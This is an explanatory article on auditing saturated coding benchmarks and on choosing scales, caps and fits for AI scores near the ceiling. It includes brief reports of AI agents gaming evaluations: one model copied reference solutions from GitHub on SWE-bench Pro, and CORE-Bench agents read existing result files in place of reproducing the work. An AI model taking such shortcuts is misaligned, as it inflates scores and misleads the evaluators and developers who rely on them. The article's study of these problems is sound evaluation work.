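Anthropic tested the first explanation. A Claude model compared each patch with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the patch had been memorised, looking for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, a cut-off that removed 8–15% of the tasks narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Before filtering, the lead on SWE-bench Verified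 was 13.1 points, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on memorisation.

The level of the score is less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Anthropic's method could also miss a model that remembers only a required name and writes the rest of the patch itself, and remembering that name is often enough to pass a faulty task. Reporting separate scores for the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 would test the explanations more directly.

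The position of the ceiling matters a lot to anyone who converts scores into another measure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* used the benchmark to estimate time horizons like those METR reports. An increase in the score from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

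### The replacement and the second audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks, designed to avoid both of the older benchmark's problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the developers took the public tasks from projects with licences that discourage use in commercial training data, and had people write fuller instructions and check the tests. OpenAI checked the new benchmark for contamination and found some, but much less often than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

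The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and model attempts. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also separately reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

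Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check only part of the requested feature. Subtracting the shares of broken tasks from 100% would therefore put the ceiling too low, at 73% or 66%. Incomplete tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the two estimates of the share of tasks whose tests reject correct work are close, at 23.3% and 24.7%.

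Other audits reached similar figures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. In October, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). About half of the 480 had problems in the grading software or environment, many of which needed only small adjustments. Apart from those and a miscellaneous group, 212 tasks had faulty instructions or tests, and 156 of these could reject correct work.

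| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | Faulty tasks | Tasks that can reject correct work | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent review | 27.4% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 34.1% | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | not given | 15–24% | 76–85% |
| Dan and colleagues, instructions and tests only | 29.0% | 21.3% | 78.7% |

The record of 80.3% is above three of these ceilings. Some of the faulty tasks may have been passable after all, but some models also copied answers. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access, the model still solved only 237 of them, and the other 114 had accounted for 15.6 points of its score. Copying during the test inflates scores just as contamination does, but a tracker can prevent it by cutting off the network and deleting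 the project's later history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than half a year after making it and named no replacement. It advised developers to examine SWE-bench Pro results carefully and called for experienced programmers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models. It argued that reports and patches from real projects make poor tasks because people wrote them for colleagues who could ask questions, and because the accompanying tests check for one particular change rather than every valid solution.

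On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of 642 tasks (99.4%), and every task was solved by at least one system. Newer models and the removal of 89 tasks explain part of the rise from about 80%, but the repairs clearly mattered. In one task, the tests required the name "Sample" for a Mac application, while the old instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". No system solved the task until the team added the missing rule to the instructions, after which all five systems the team checked solved it.

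A repair can also make a task too easy by giving away the solution. The team therefore required new instructions to describe behaviour rather than code. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then wrote a patch from each edited text, and the team kept the edit only if the patch passed the hidden tests. This check confirms that the new instructions are sufficient, but they could still give more help than necessary.

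### What an audit of failed tasks misses

An audit that starts from failed tasks finds faults that lower scores but misses faults that raise them. OpenAI's first audit did not examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. If their tests were weak, o3 may have passed some with incomplete fixes. If o3 passed some from memory, their tests may reject correct solutions from a model that hasn't memorized the answer, which would put the true ceiling below 83.6%.

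An audit that examines only failed attempts can miss many suspicious tasks. Dan and colleagues checked SWE-bench Pro for faults in two ways. One audit compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, regardless of the models' results, and flagged 161 tasks. The other examined failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and flagged 54 tasks, of which 39 were new. Looking only at failures would have found 54 of the 200 suspicious tasks. Engineers later rejected some of the flags, but they removed 33 tasks for inadequate tests. One of these required the model to add a cache, which stores data for reuse, but a version that stored nothing could pass.

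The CORE-Bench team also checked successful runs. According to *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, they used language models to search the logs for cases where an agent had skipped the real work, such as by reading a result from an existing file instead of reproducing it. Of 45 tasks, they found 15 with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal either problem.

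Auditing only failures also favours the models whose failures the auditors examine. If they examine o3's failures, for example, they may remove a task whose test wrongly rejects o3's solution, but they won't review a task whose test wrongly rejects only another model's solution. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models in the failure audit of SWE-bench Pro, leads the repaired benchmark. It may be the best model, but a tracker can reduce the risk of bias by collecting failures from models by several developers. The SWE-Gym auditors went further by reviewing tasks without seeing how often models passed them.

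Reviewing every task takes a long time. On SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks alone. Reviewing a random sample of passed tasks is faster and still gives an estimate of how many are faulty. If reviewers checked 50 of the 362 unaudited tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found five faulty, the best estimate would be 36 faulty tasks among the 362, with a plausible range of about 16 to 77. The reviewers would also need to record whether each faulty task rejects correct work, which lowers the highest achievable score, or accepts incomplete work, which inflates models' scores.

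## Choosing a scale for scores near the ceiling

The choice of scale can determine whether readers see progress slowing down, holding steady or speeding up. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, as does going from 80% to 90%, so the two steps are the same size on a logarithmic chart of errors. On a linear chart of accuracy, the first step is only a tenth as large as the second.

Sarah Constantin had concluded from shrinking gains in accuracy that progress in image recognition was slowing, but revised that view in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) after changing the scale. On a chart of the negative logarithm of the error rate, the same ImageNet records looked like a straight line. Constantin then plotted six other image datasets the same way. All of them rose, except possibly MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and some were clearly straight.

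### Three scales and their equal steps

If *s* is a model's accuracy, its error rate is 1 − *s*, and the three common scales are:

- Accuracy: *s*. Equal steps are equal numbers of tasks.
- Log error: −ln(1 − *s*), where ln is the natural logarithm and the minus sign puts better models higher. Equal steps are equal percentage cuts in errors, and each halving adds 0.693.
- Log odds: ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, and equal steps multiply them by the same factor. Doubling the odds takes a model from 50% to 67%, then to 80%, 89% and 94%.

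The table shows how far a gain of one percentage point moves a model on each logarithmic scale.

| Change in accuracy | Change in log error | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.010 | 0.703 |
| 50% to 51% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.693 | 0.703 |

Log odds equal log error plus ln *s*. When the score *s* is close to 1, ln *s* is close to zero, so the two scales are almost the same near the ceiling but very different near the bottom. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes numbered levels of AI autonomy, allows either scale for defining the step between levels. A one-unit step from 50% leads to 81.6% in log error but 73.1% in log odds, while a one-unit step from 90% leads to 96.3% and 96.1%, respectively.

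The choice of scale can matter a lot for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-2, where the leading score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 37.6% in December 2025 and 95.8% in November 2026.

| Average gain per month | Accuracy | Log error | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | 4.9 points | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| December 2025 to November 2026 | 5.3 points | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Progress in the second period was about as fast as in the first when measured by accuracy, four times as fast by log error, and about a fifth slower by log odds.

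### What each scale is good for

Accuracy is a good scale for readers who want to know how much work a model can finish. If a company gives a model 1,000 tasks like those in the benchmark, each additional percentage point means ten more finished tasks, whether the model started at 50% or 98%. But when accuracy flattens near the ceiling, that isn't evidence that models are improving more slowly.

Log error suits a reader who has to deal with the failures. Someone who checks and repairs a model's mistakes has half as much repairing to do when accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. The gain is even more valuable when a job consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how long such a job can be. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *H* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*H*.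 Setting this to 50% and solving for *H* gives:

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

*H* is about 3 steps at 80% accuracy per step, nearly 7 at 90%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. When *p* is close to 1, −ln(*p*) is almost equal to the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles *H*. Log error is then the logarithm of *H*, plus a constant.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a number for each word in a list and asking them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the best model that answered without reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes, which made further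 mistakes more likely. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. A score on short tasks therefore doesn't determine how long a job a model can do, and many benchmark questions don't resemble steps in a longer job.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites another argument for log error, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines". Karpathy observed that each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same engineering work. Each nine is also the same distance in log error, 2.3 units. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb and not a measurement, but if it holds in general, equal steps on the chart represent equal effort.

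Log odds work at both ends of the scale. When a model goes from 1% to 2%, its successes double, but log error barely changes. Log odds also have a basis in the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which each player has a strength and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares this to a draw in which each player puts tickets into a hat. If a benchmark question takes the place of one player, a model that doubles its strength doubles its odds of answering each question correctly.

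A model can double its odds of passing every question without doubling the odds calculated from its overall score. Suppose it passes 99% of the easy half of a benchmark and 1% of the hard half, for a total of 50%. Doubling its odds on every question raises the total only to 50.7%. The log odds of the total rise by 0.03, while the log odds on each question rise by 0.69. On a benchmark with a gap in difficulty, steady progress can look like a plateau on any of the three scales.

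Studies of real scores give log odds some support. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits the best GPQA scores against the computing power used in training. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that becomes a straight line in log odds, fitted about as well as a more flexible one. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to rate AI models' answers to thousands of workplace tasks. The odds that an answer was usable without edits rose steadily with the models' release dates. On tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the success rate rose from 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025.

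A straight line in log odds curves slightly in log error. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, but this applies only to the middle of their curves. When log odds grow steadily, log error falls at a rate proportional to accuracy, *s*, so a halving time of 2.5 years at 65% accuracy would shorten to about 1.6 years near 100%.

The researchers forecast success rates between 88% and 97% by 2030, but this range depends on the shape of the curve they fit. Most of their data lie between 44% and 67%, where many curves look alike. A second S-shaped curve gave similar results, but they warn that other shapes could materially change the forecast near the ceiling.

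### How logarithmic scales magnify noise

To find the standard error of a score on a new scale, multiply its standard error in accuracy by the slope of that scale. The slope of −ln(1 − *s*) is 1/(1 − *s*), which gives:

standard error of log error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*) / (1 − *s*) = √(*s* / (*n*(1 − *s*)))

The same method gives a standard error of 1 / √(*n* × *s*(1 − *s*)) for log odds. Since *n*(1 − *s*) is the number of failed questions, both standard errors are close to one divided by the square root of the number of failures when *s* is near 1. On a 500-question benchmark, the standard error of log error is 0.13 at a score of 90% (50 failures) and 0.44 at 99% (five failures).

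When scores are plotted by the logarithm of the error rate, five more correct answers on a 500-question test move a model by 0.105 between 90% and 91%, but by 0.693 between 98% and 99%. Luck alone can easily produce the second change. A model that fails five questions on average could fail three on one sample of questions and seven on another. Those results are ln(7/3), or 0.85, apart, which is more than the change from 98% to 99%.

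Changing the scale doesn't change the strength of the evidence. On a 500-question benchmark, the gap between 98% and 99% is about 1.3 standard errors in both accuracy and log error, if the two models' errors are independent. A reader may see a large jump at the end of the line without knowing that it comes from five questions. Error bars help, although the standard error formula becomes unreliable when there are only a few failures. A perfect score has no finite value on either logarithmic scale, so a tracker that uses these scales must set a limit for extreme scores or fit the trend without taking their logarithm.

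*a benchmark is a sensor* calculates the same effect for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built on log odds. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, would place a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. These margins assume that scores are equally noisy everywhere, though the post notes that they vary less near the ends. If the noise instead shrinks in proportion to √(*s*(1 − *s*)), as Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes, the second margin would be about 1.7, still more than twice the first.

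More questions would reduce the noise, but the number needed grows quickly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million questions. The paper also describes a way to use fewer questions when maths problems are generated from templates, in which a computer fills in names and numbers. Failures on these problems cluster on a few values. On one template, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Sampling such values more often, then correcting for the oversampling, reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of up to 156.

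This method separated models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, two models failed 0.025% and 0.061% of the time. That gap is only 0.04 percentage points of accuracy, but it is 0.88 in log error, which is larger than the gap between 98% and 99% accuracy on the same scale. But these results depend heavily on which questions the template can produce. Leaving the fraction 2/7 out of the questions would have cut the OpenAI model's failures by about four-fifths.

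### How faulty tasks hide progress

Noise can make a lucky score look like a breakthrough, and faulty tasks can hide real progress, as they may have done on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose that 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass and that the models' error rate on the rest halves in each period. The observed error rate is then 3% plus 97% of the error rate on the passable tasks.

| Period | True error | Observed error | Halvings shown since the last period |
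|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18.5% | |
| 2 | 8% | 10.8% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 4% | 6.9% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.9% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.0% | 0.32 |

The models' true error rate halves each period, but by the last period the chart shows only a third of a halving. Log odds show almost the same slowdown. Faulty tasks distort accuracy less, because they shrink every gain by the same 3% and leave the shape of the curve unchanged.

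Even a few faulty tasks can reverse a conclusion about whether progress has slowed. In log odds, progress on ARC-AGI-2 was about a fifth slower in the second period than in the first. If 3% of its tasks were impossible to pass, correcting the scores for this would make progress slightly faster in the second period (0.44 a month) than in the first (0.43).

### Three remedies and what they cost

#### Subtracting the error floor

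If a tracker knows the share *f* of tasks that no model can pass, it can recover the true error rate:

true error = (observed error − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

Epoch AI makes an equivalent correction in its index. According to its *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's lower tiers had errors, so the index treats 57% as the maximum score and rescales a raw score of 50% to 88%. It also rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing earns zero. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies both corrections to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, by calculating (score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate) and replacing negative results with zero.

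The correction is very sensitive to *f* near the ceiling. In the example above, subtracting 3% leaves a final error rate of 1%. Subtracting 2% leaves 2%, and progress still seems to slow down. Subtracting 3.5% leaves 0.5%, and progress seems to speed up. Subtracting 4% leaves no positive error rate, so the logarithm is undefined. This also happens when models pass tasks that auditors thought impossible. Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified would become 112% if a tracker divided it by the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit.

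An audit is a more reliable way to estimate the floor than finding the level at which scores seem to flatten. A curve can flatten because it is approaching a floor or because progress is slowing, and a few noisy points rarely show which. For example, the observed errors in the table also fit a curve with no floor, 18.5 / *t*^0.93 for period *t*. This curve gives 18.5%, 9.7%, 6.7%, 5.1% and 4.1%, each within one standard error of the observed value on a benchmark of 500 questions. But the forecast error rate never goes below 3% with a 3% floor, while without a floor it reaches 1% around the 23rd period.

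*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) makes a similar argument in general terms. In the curves it studies, the floor and the shape are not independent, so a fitted floor doesn't measure the true one. The fits in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) support this. The paper fitted a flexible curve to the scores of models of increasing size. The curve's parameters imply that accuracy would eventually reach 152% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and level off at 57% on HumanEval, a score that stronger models passed long ago.

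*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found a large irreducible error on the mathematics benchmark MATH, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, and attributes it to the benchmark's difficulty rather than to faulty tasks. The best score on MATH-500, a subset of the same problems, has since reached 99.2%. A tracker should therefore subtract an error floor only if it comes from an audit. If the audit identified the individual faulty tasks, it is better to remove them and rescore the models.

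#### Weighting scores by their precision

A standard way to deal with unequal noise is to weight each point by one divided by its squared standard error. For log error, the weight is *n*(1 − *s*) / *s*. A model at 99% then counts about an eleventh as much as one at 90%, so a lucky jump near the ceiling has much less effect on the fitted trend.

The weights give the newest models, which people most want to know about, the least influence on the trend line. They also bias the trend downward, because they depend on the scores and count unlucky results more than lucky ones. A model that should fail five of 500 questions gets a weight of 3.0 if it happens to fail only three, and 7.1 if it happens to fail seven.

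Fitting the numbers of passes and failures directly avoids this problem. The tracker assumes that log odds follow a line and finds the line that makes the observed counts most likely. Mertens and colleagues fit individual ratings in this way. The method can also handle perfect scores. A model with a true accuracy of 99% would answer all 500 questions correctly less than 1% of the time, while one with 99.9% would do so 61% of the time. A perfect score therefore raises the line by a finite amount. The method doesn't correct for faulty tasks, so the tracker still has to remove those first.

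#### Using only the middle of the range

Between about 20% and 80%, scores separate models well and the choice of scale matters less, so a tracker can fit its trend using only scores in that range. Epoch AI's index is less strict. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's rescaled scores are between 10% and 90%, but then uses all of that model's scores. For its indices of single fields such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

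A strict cut-off discards information about the best models and can leave very few data points, since leading models now cross the middle of some benchmarks within months. It also biases the remaining scores downward near the limit. With a limit of 95%, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 95% stays in the data only when it scores below that by chance, which makes progress seem to slow down just before the limit.

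The best approach for a single benchmark is to remove tasks that an audit found faulty, fit the counts in log odds, and publish plain accuracy next to the result. Log error is a good alternative to log odds if the question is about reliability and all the scores are high.

### What trackers and researchers do near the ceiling

Few of them take logarithms of raw scores without any other adjustment. Most correct the scores first or limit how much extreme scores can affect the fit.

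| Source | Scale | Treatment of extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Log odds | Corrects for guessing and known faults, then limits scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Log odds | Fit individual successes and failures, and fade the parts of the chart that go beyond the data |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Logarithm of −ln(*s*) | Correct for guessing and assume a ceiling of 100%, with a variant for faulty tasks |
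| Kim and colleagues | Failure rate | Ask more questions of the kind the model tends to fail |

The scale that Krajewski and colleagues use amounts to log error near the ceiling, because −ln(*s*) is almost equal to the error rate when *s* is near 1. They found that −ln(*s*) falls as a power of training compute. Their formula predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more training than those in the fit, with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for the flexible curve. This is direct evidence that a logarithmic scale can make progress predictable, but only for models of up to 17 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

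Another option is to plot accuracy and let the trend line curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits two kinds of S-shaped curve and a straight line to the record scores on each benchmark, and uses whichever fits best. The chart is easy to read, but an S-shaped curve has its own ceiling, which carries the same risks as any other fitted error floor.

### The dispute over the vertical axis

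Trackers usually use scores to chart AI capability in general. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure is good enough for this. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. To say that progress is speeding up, a tracker needs an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does.

Log odds don't solve this problem, because they measure success at answering questions. A student who gets six out of ten maths questions right has 2.25 times the odds of one who gets four, but that doesn't make the first student 2.25 times as good at maths. The value of a gain also depends on what the system is used for. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters. In scientific research, even occasional breakthroughs could be transformative, and a higher success rate might add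 little.

METR's time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that they are proportional to capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would have brought more progress than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is an increase of 1.3 doublings. Lewis also finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with the horizon doubling about every six percentage points. The same results can therefore show exponential growth when measured by horizon and roughly linear growth when measured by the share of tasks completed.

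Epoch AI partly accepts this. In its FAQ, it describes its index as linear in the sense that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. When the index launched, for instance, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

A stronger reply is that the index doesn't assume steady growth over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale without using release dates, so if the result is a straight line that suddenly becomes steeper, something has changed. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It found an acceleration on three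 of the four measures it examined, including time horizons.

Lewis replies that the benchmarks may have changed rather than the pace of progress. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the mathematics and coding that reasoning models are good at. The statistical model can adjust for such differences only if every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis considers doubtful. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so its trend doesn't depend on joining old and new tests. Epoch AI suggests that progress there was steady because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so it can't settle the question.

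Anchoring the scale to something outside AI could help. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares how long 228 software tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI. The logarithm of human time predicts difficulty well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, where a doubling of human time doesn't represent the same increase in difficulty as it does elsewhere. Lewis also points out that human time may grow exponentially with difficulty, in which case a rising time horizon would reflect how people slow down on harder tasks as much as how AI improves.

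The choice of curve matters even more for forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data and predicts a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's exponential trend keeps rising. The paper acknowledges that the plateau is built into its model unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs.

Some findings don't depend on the vertical scale, such as when a model first passed 90% or how many months one developer took to match another's score. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order gives the same answers, because these findings compare dates. They do require a benchmark that still separates the models. On a saturated benchmark, a developer that is a year behind can tie with the leader, which reduces the measured lag to zero.

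## Capping scores and reporting results beyond the limit

If a model answers every question on a test, a tracker learns that the model is at least that good, but not how much harder a test it could have passed. Trackers handle results at or beyond the end of a scale in three ways:

- Capping, also called clipping or clamping, replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself.
- Censoring records only that the value is "at least" the limit.
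- An admission rule leaves a model out until it has enough scores in the middle of the range.

Suppose a model's true value is 6 on a scale that works only up to 4. With a cap, the model gets a 4, which looks like any other measurement. With censoring, it gets "at least 4". With an admission rule, it may get no value.

### The limits that trackers use

Epoch AI's capabilities index has a cap and an admission rule. Epoch AI models each benchmark score as a random draw from a beta distribution, which only produces values strictly between 0 and 1, so it clips all scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting the index.

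The index's allowance for noise reduces the effect of choosing 0.999 as the cap. On the ARC-AGI benchmark, each index point adds 0.21 to a model's expected log odds. If the index treated a clipped perfect score as the model's expected score, the model would land 33 points above the level at which models score 50%, compared with 22 points under a cap of 0.99. Because the index allows for noise, a somewhat lower expected score can also explain a perfect result. If scores in the middle of the scale vary by about 10 percentage points, the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumptions, the expected score that best explains a clipped score of 99.9% is 98.8%. For a clipped score of 99%, it is 97.4%. The two caps then place the model 21 and 17 points above the 50% level. This four-point difference is still more than three months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, although results on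 other benchmarks would reduce it.

The admission rule requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes models whose ability can't be estimated well from the data. If all of a model's scores are close to 1, any sufficiently high ability fits them about equally well, so the estimate depends mainly on the cap and the starting assumptions. A qualifying model's extreme scores remain in the data, so the cap still affects its estimate.

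This rule can exclude the strongest models when trackers most want to measure them. For example, if Epoch AI had a new model's scores on eight benchmarks and five were above 90%, only three would be in the required range. The model would stay out of the index until someone ran it on a harder benchmark. Meanwhile, an older, weaker model would remain at the top of the chart, and progress would seem to have stopped.

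Artificial Analysis uses a cap for a different purpose. AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, produces Elo ratings, which come from chess and summarise how often each model wins head-to-head comparisons. Elo ratings have no natural maximum, so the firm has to convert them before it can average them with percentages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the formula:

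AA-Briefcase score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

The formula doesn't specify the limits of the clamp, but 0 and 1 are the natural choice, and models would reach them at ratings of 500 and 2,500. The firm sets the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning to 1,000, which gives it a score of 0.25. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 index points.

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Against GPT-5.5, a model at the lower limit would win about one comparison in 19, while a model at the upper limit would win about 5,600 for every loss. The lower limit is therefore much more likely to affect models near the anchor's level. It gives all very weak models the same score, which does little harm to a chart of the leading models.

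Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so adding newer models doesn't change older ratings. But it reserves the right to update the formula as models improve. For example, replacing the 2,000 in the formula with 3,000 would lower GPT-5.5's score on AA-Briefcase from 0.25 to 0.17 and its index value by 1.25 points.

### How high to set a cap

On a short test, the choice of cap can change a model's log odds more than any single question. A model that gets 39 of 40 questions right has log odds of 3.7. If it gets all 40 right, its log odds rise to 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 but to 4.6 with a cap of 0.99. Going from 38 to 39 correct answers adds 0.7. The last question therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as the one before it under the higher cap, and about 1.3 times as much under the lower one.

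The right cap depends on the number of questions. A common statistical correction adds half a success and half a failure to every model's count before calculating the odds. A perfect score on 40 questions becomes 40.5 successes to 0.5 failures, which gives log odds of 4.4. On 500 questions, the same correction gives 6.9. A cap of 0.999 is therefore about right for a test of 500 questions, and 0.99 for a test of about 50. The Artificial Analysis index still includes a test of about that size, a 40-problem subset of CritPt, though it runs each problem five times and doesn't convert the scores to log odds.

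A cap can also be too low for a large test. Kim and colleagues measured a difference between two models with accuracies above 99.9%, but the models would tie under a cap of 0.999.

Capping can also hide an error in the estimated ceiling. An automatic cap would reduce Claude Mythos Preview's ceiling-adjusted score on SWE-bench Verified from 112% to 99.9%, hiding the fact that the model had passed tasks the auditors considered faulty. Tracker maintainers should investigate scores above the estimated ceiling before capping them.

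### What a cap does to a trend

Capping values can make steady progress look like a slowdown. For example, if the best model improves by one unit a year, its values over six years are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A tracker that caps values at 4 records 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and a straight-line fit has a slope of 0.63 instead of 1. As the tracker adds more capped results, the slope falls to 0.40 after eight years and 0.28 after ten.

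If the tracker reports the last two values as "at least 4" instead, it can use a censored regression, also known as a Tobit model. As in ordinary regression, the method looks for a line *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the year, that makes the observed data most probable. An exact value counts in favour of lines that pass close to it. For a value known only to be at least *L*, the method uses the probability that the true value lies at or beyond the limit:

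P(value ≥ *L*) = Φ((*a* + *bt* − *L*) / σ)

Here σ is the typical distance of values from the line, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*.

In the fifth year, with a σ of 0.5, the true line predicts 5, which gives a result of "at least 4" a probability of 98%. The line with a slope of 0.63 predicts 3.94, which gives the same result a probability of only 45%. Ordinary regression on the capped data favours the flatter line in that year, because its prediction is only 0.06 from the recorded 4, while the true line's is a whole unit away. In this example, the censored regression recovers the slope of 1, because the true line passes through all four exact values and satisfies both bounds.

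Censored regression works only if progress follows the same line beyond the limit as before it. With a limit of 4, the tracker would record the same data and get the same slope whether the true values were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16. The method can prevent a false slowdown, but it can't detect a real change of pace beyond the limit. It also assumes that errors are normally distributed with the same spread throughout, and that every value reported as "at least 4" really is 4 or more.

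The same choice arises when METR times people on its tasks. When someone works on a task for five hours and fails, METR could record that the task takes more than five hours. This approach, called survival analysis, would lengthen the estimated task times. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and in those cases "more than five hours" could be false.

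*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time of those horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all task times by the same factor shifts the trend up on a logarithmic chart without making it steeper. The treatment of censored results can therefore change a single model's time horizon substantially while barely affecting the estimated growth rate.

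### METR's 16-hour limit

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were that long. The day METR added the model to its chart, it also posted a warning on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

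Five tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model passed three of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the rate is above or below 50%.

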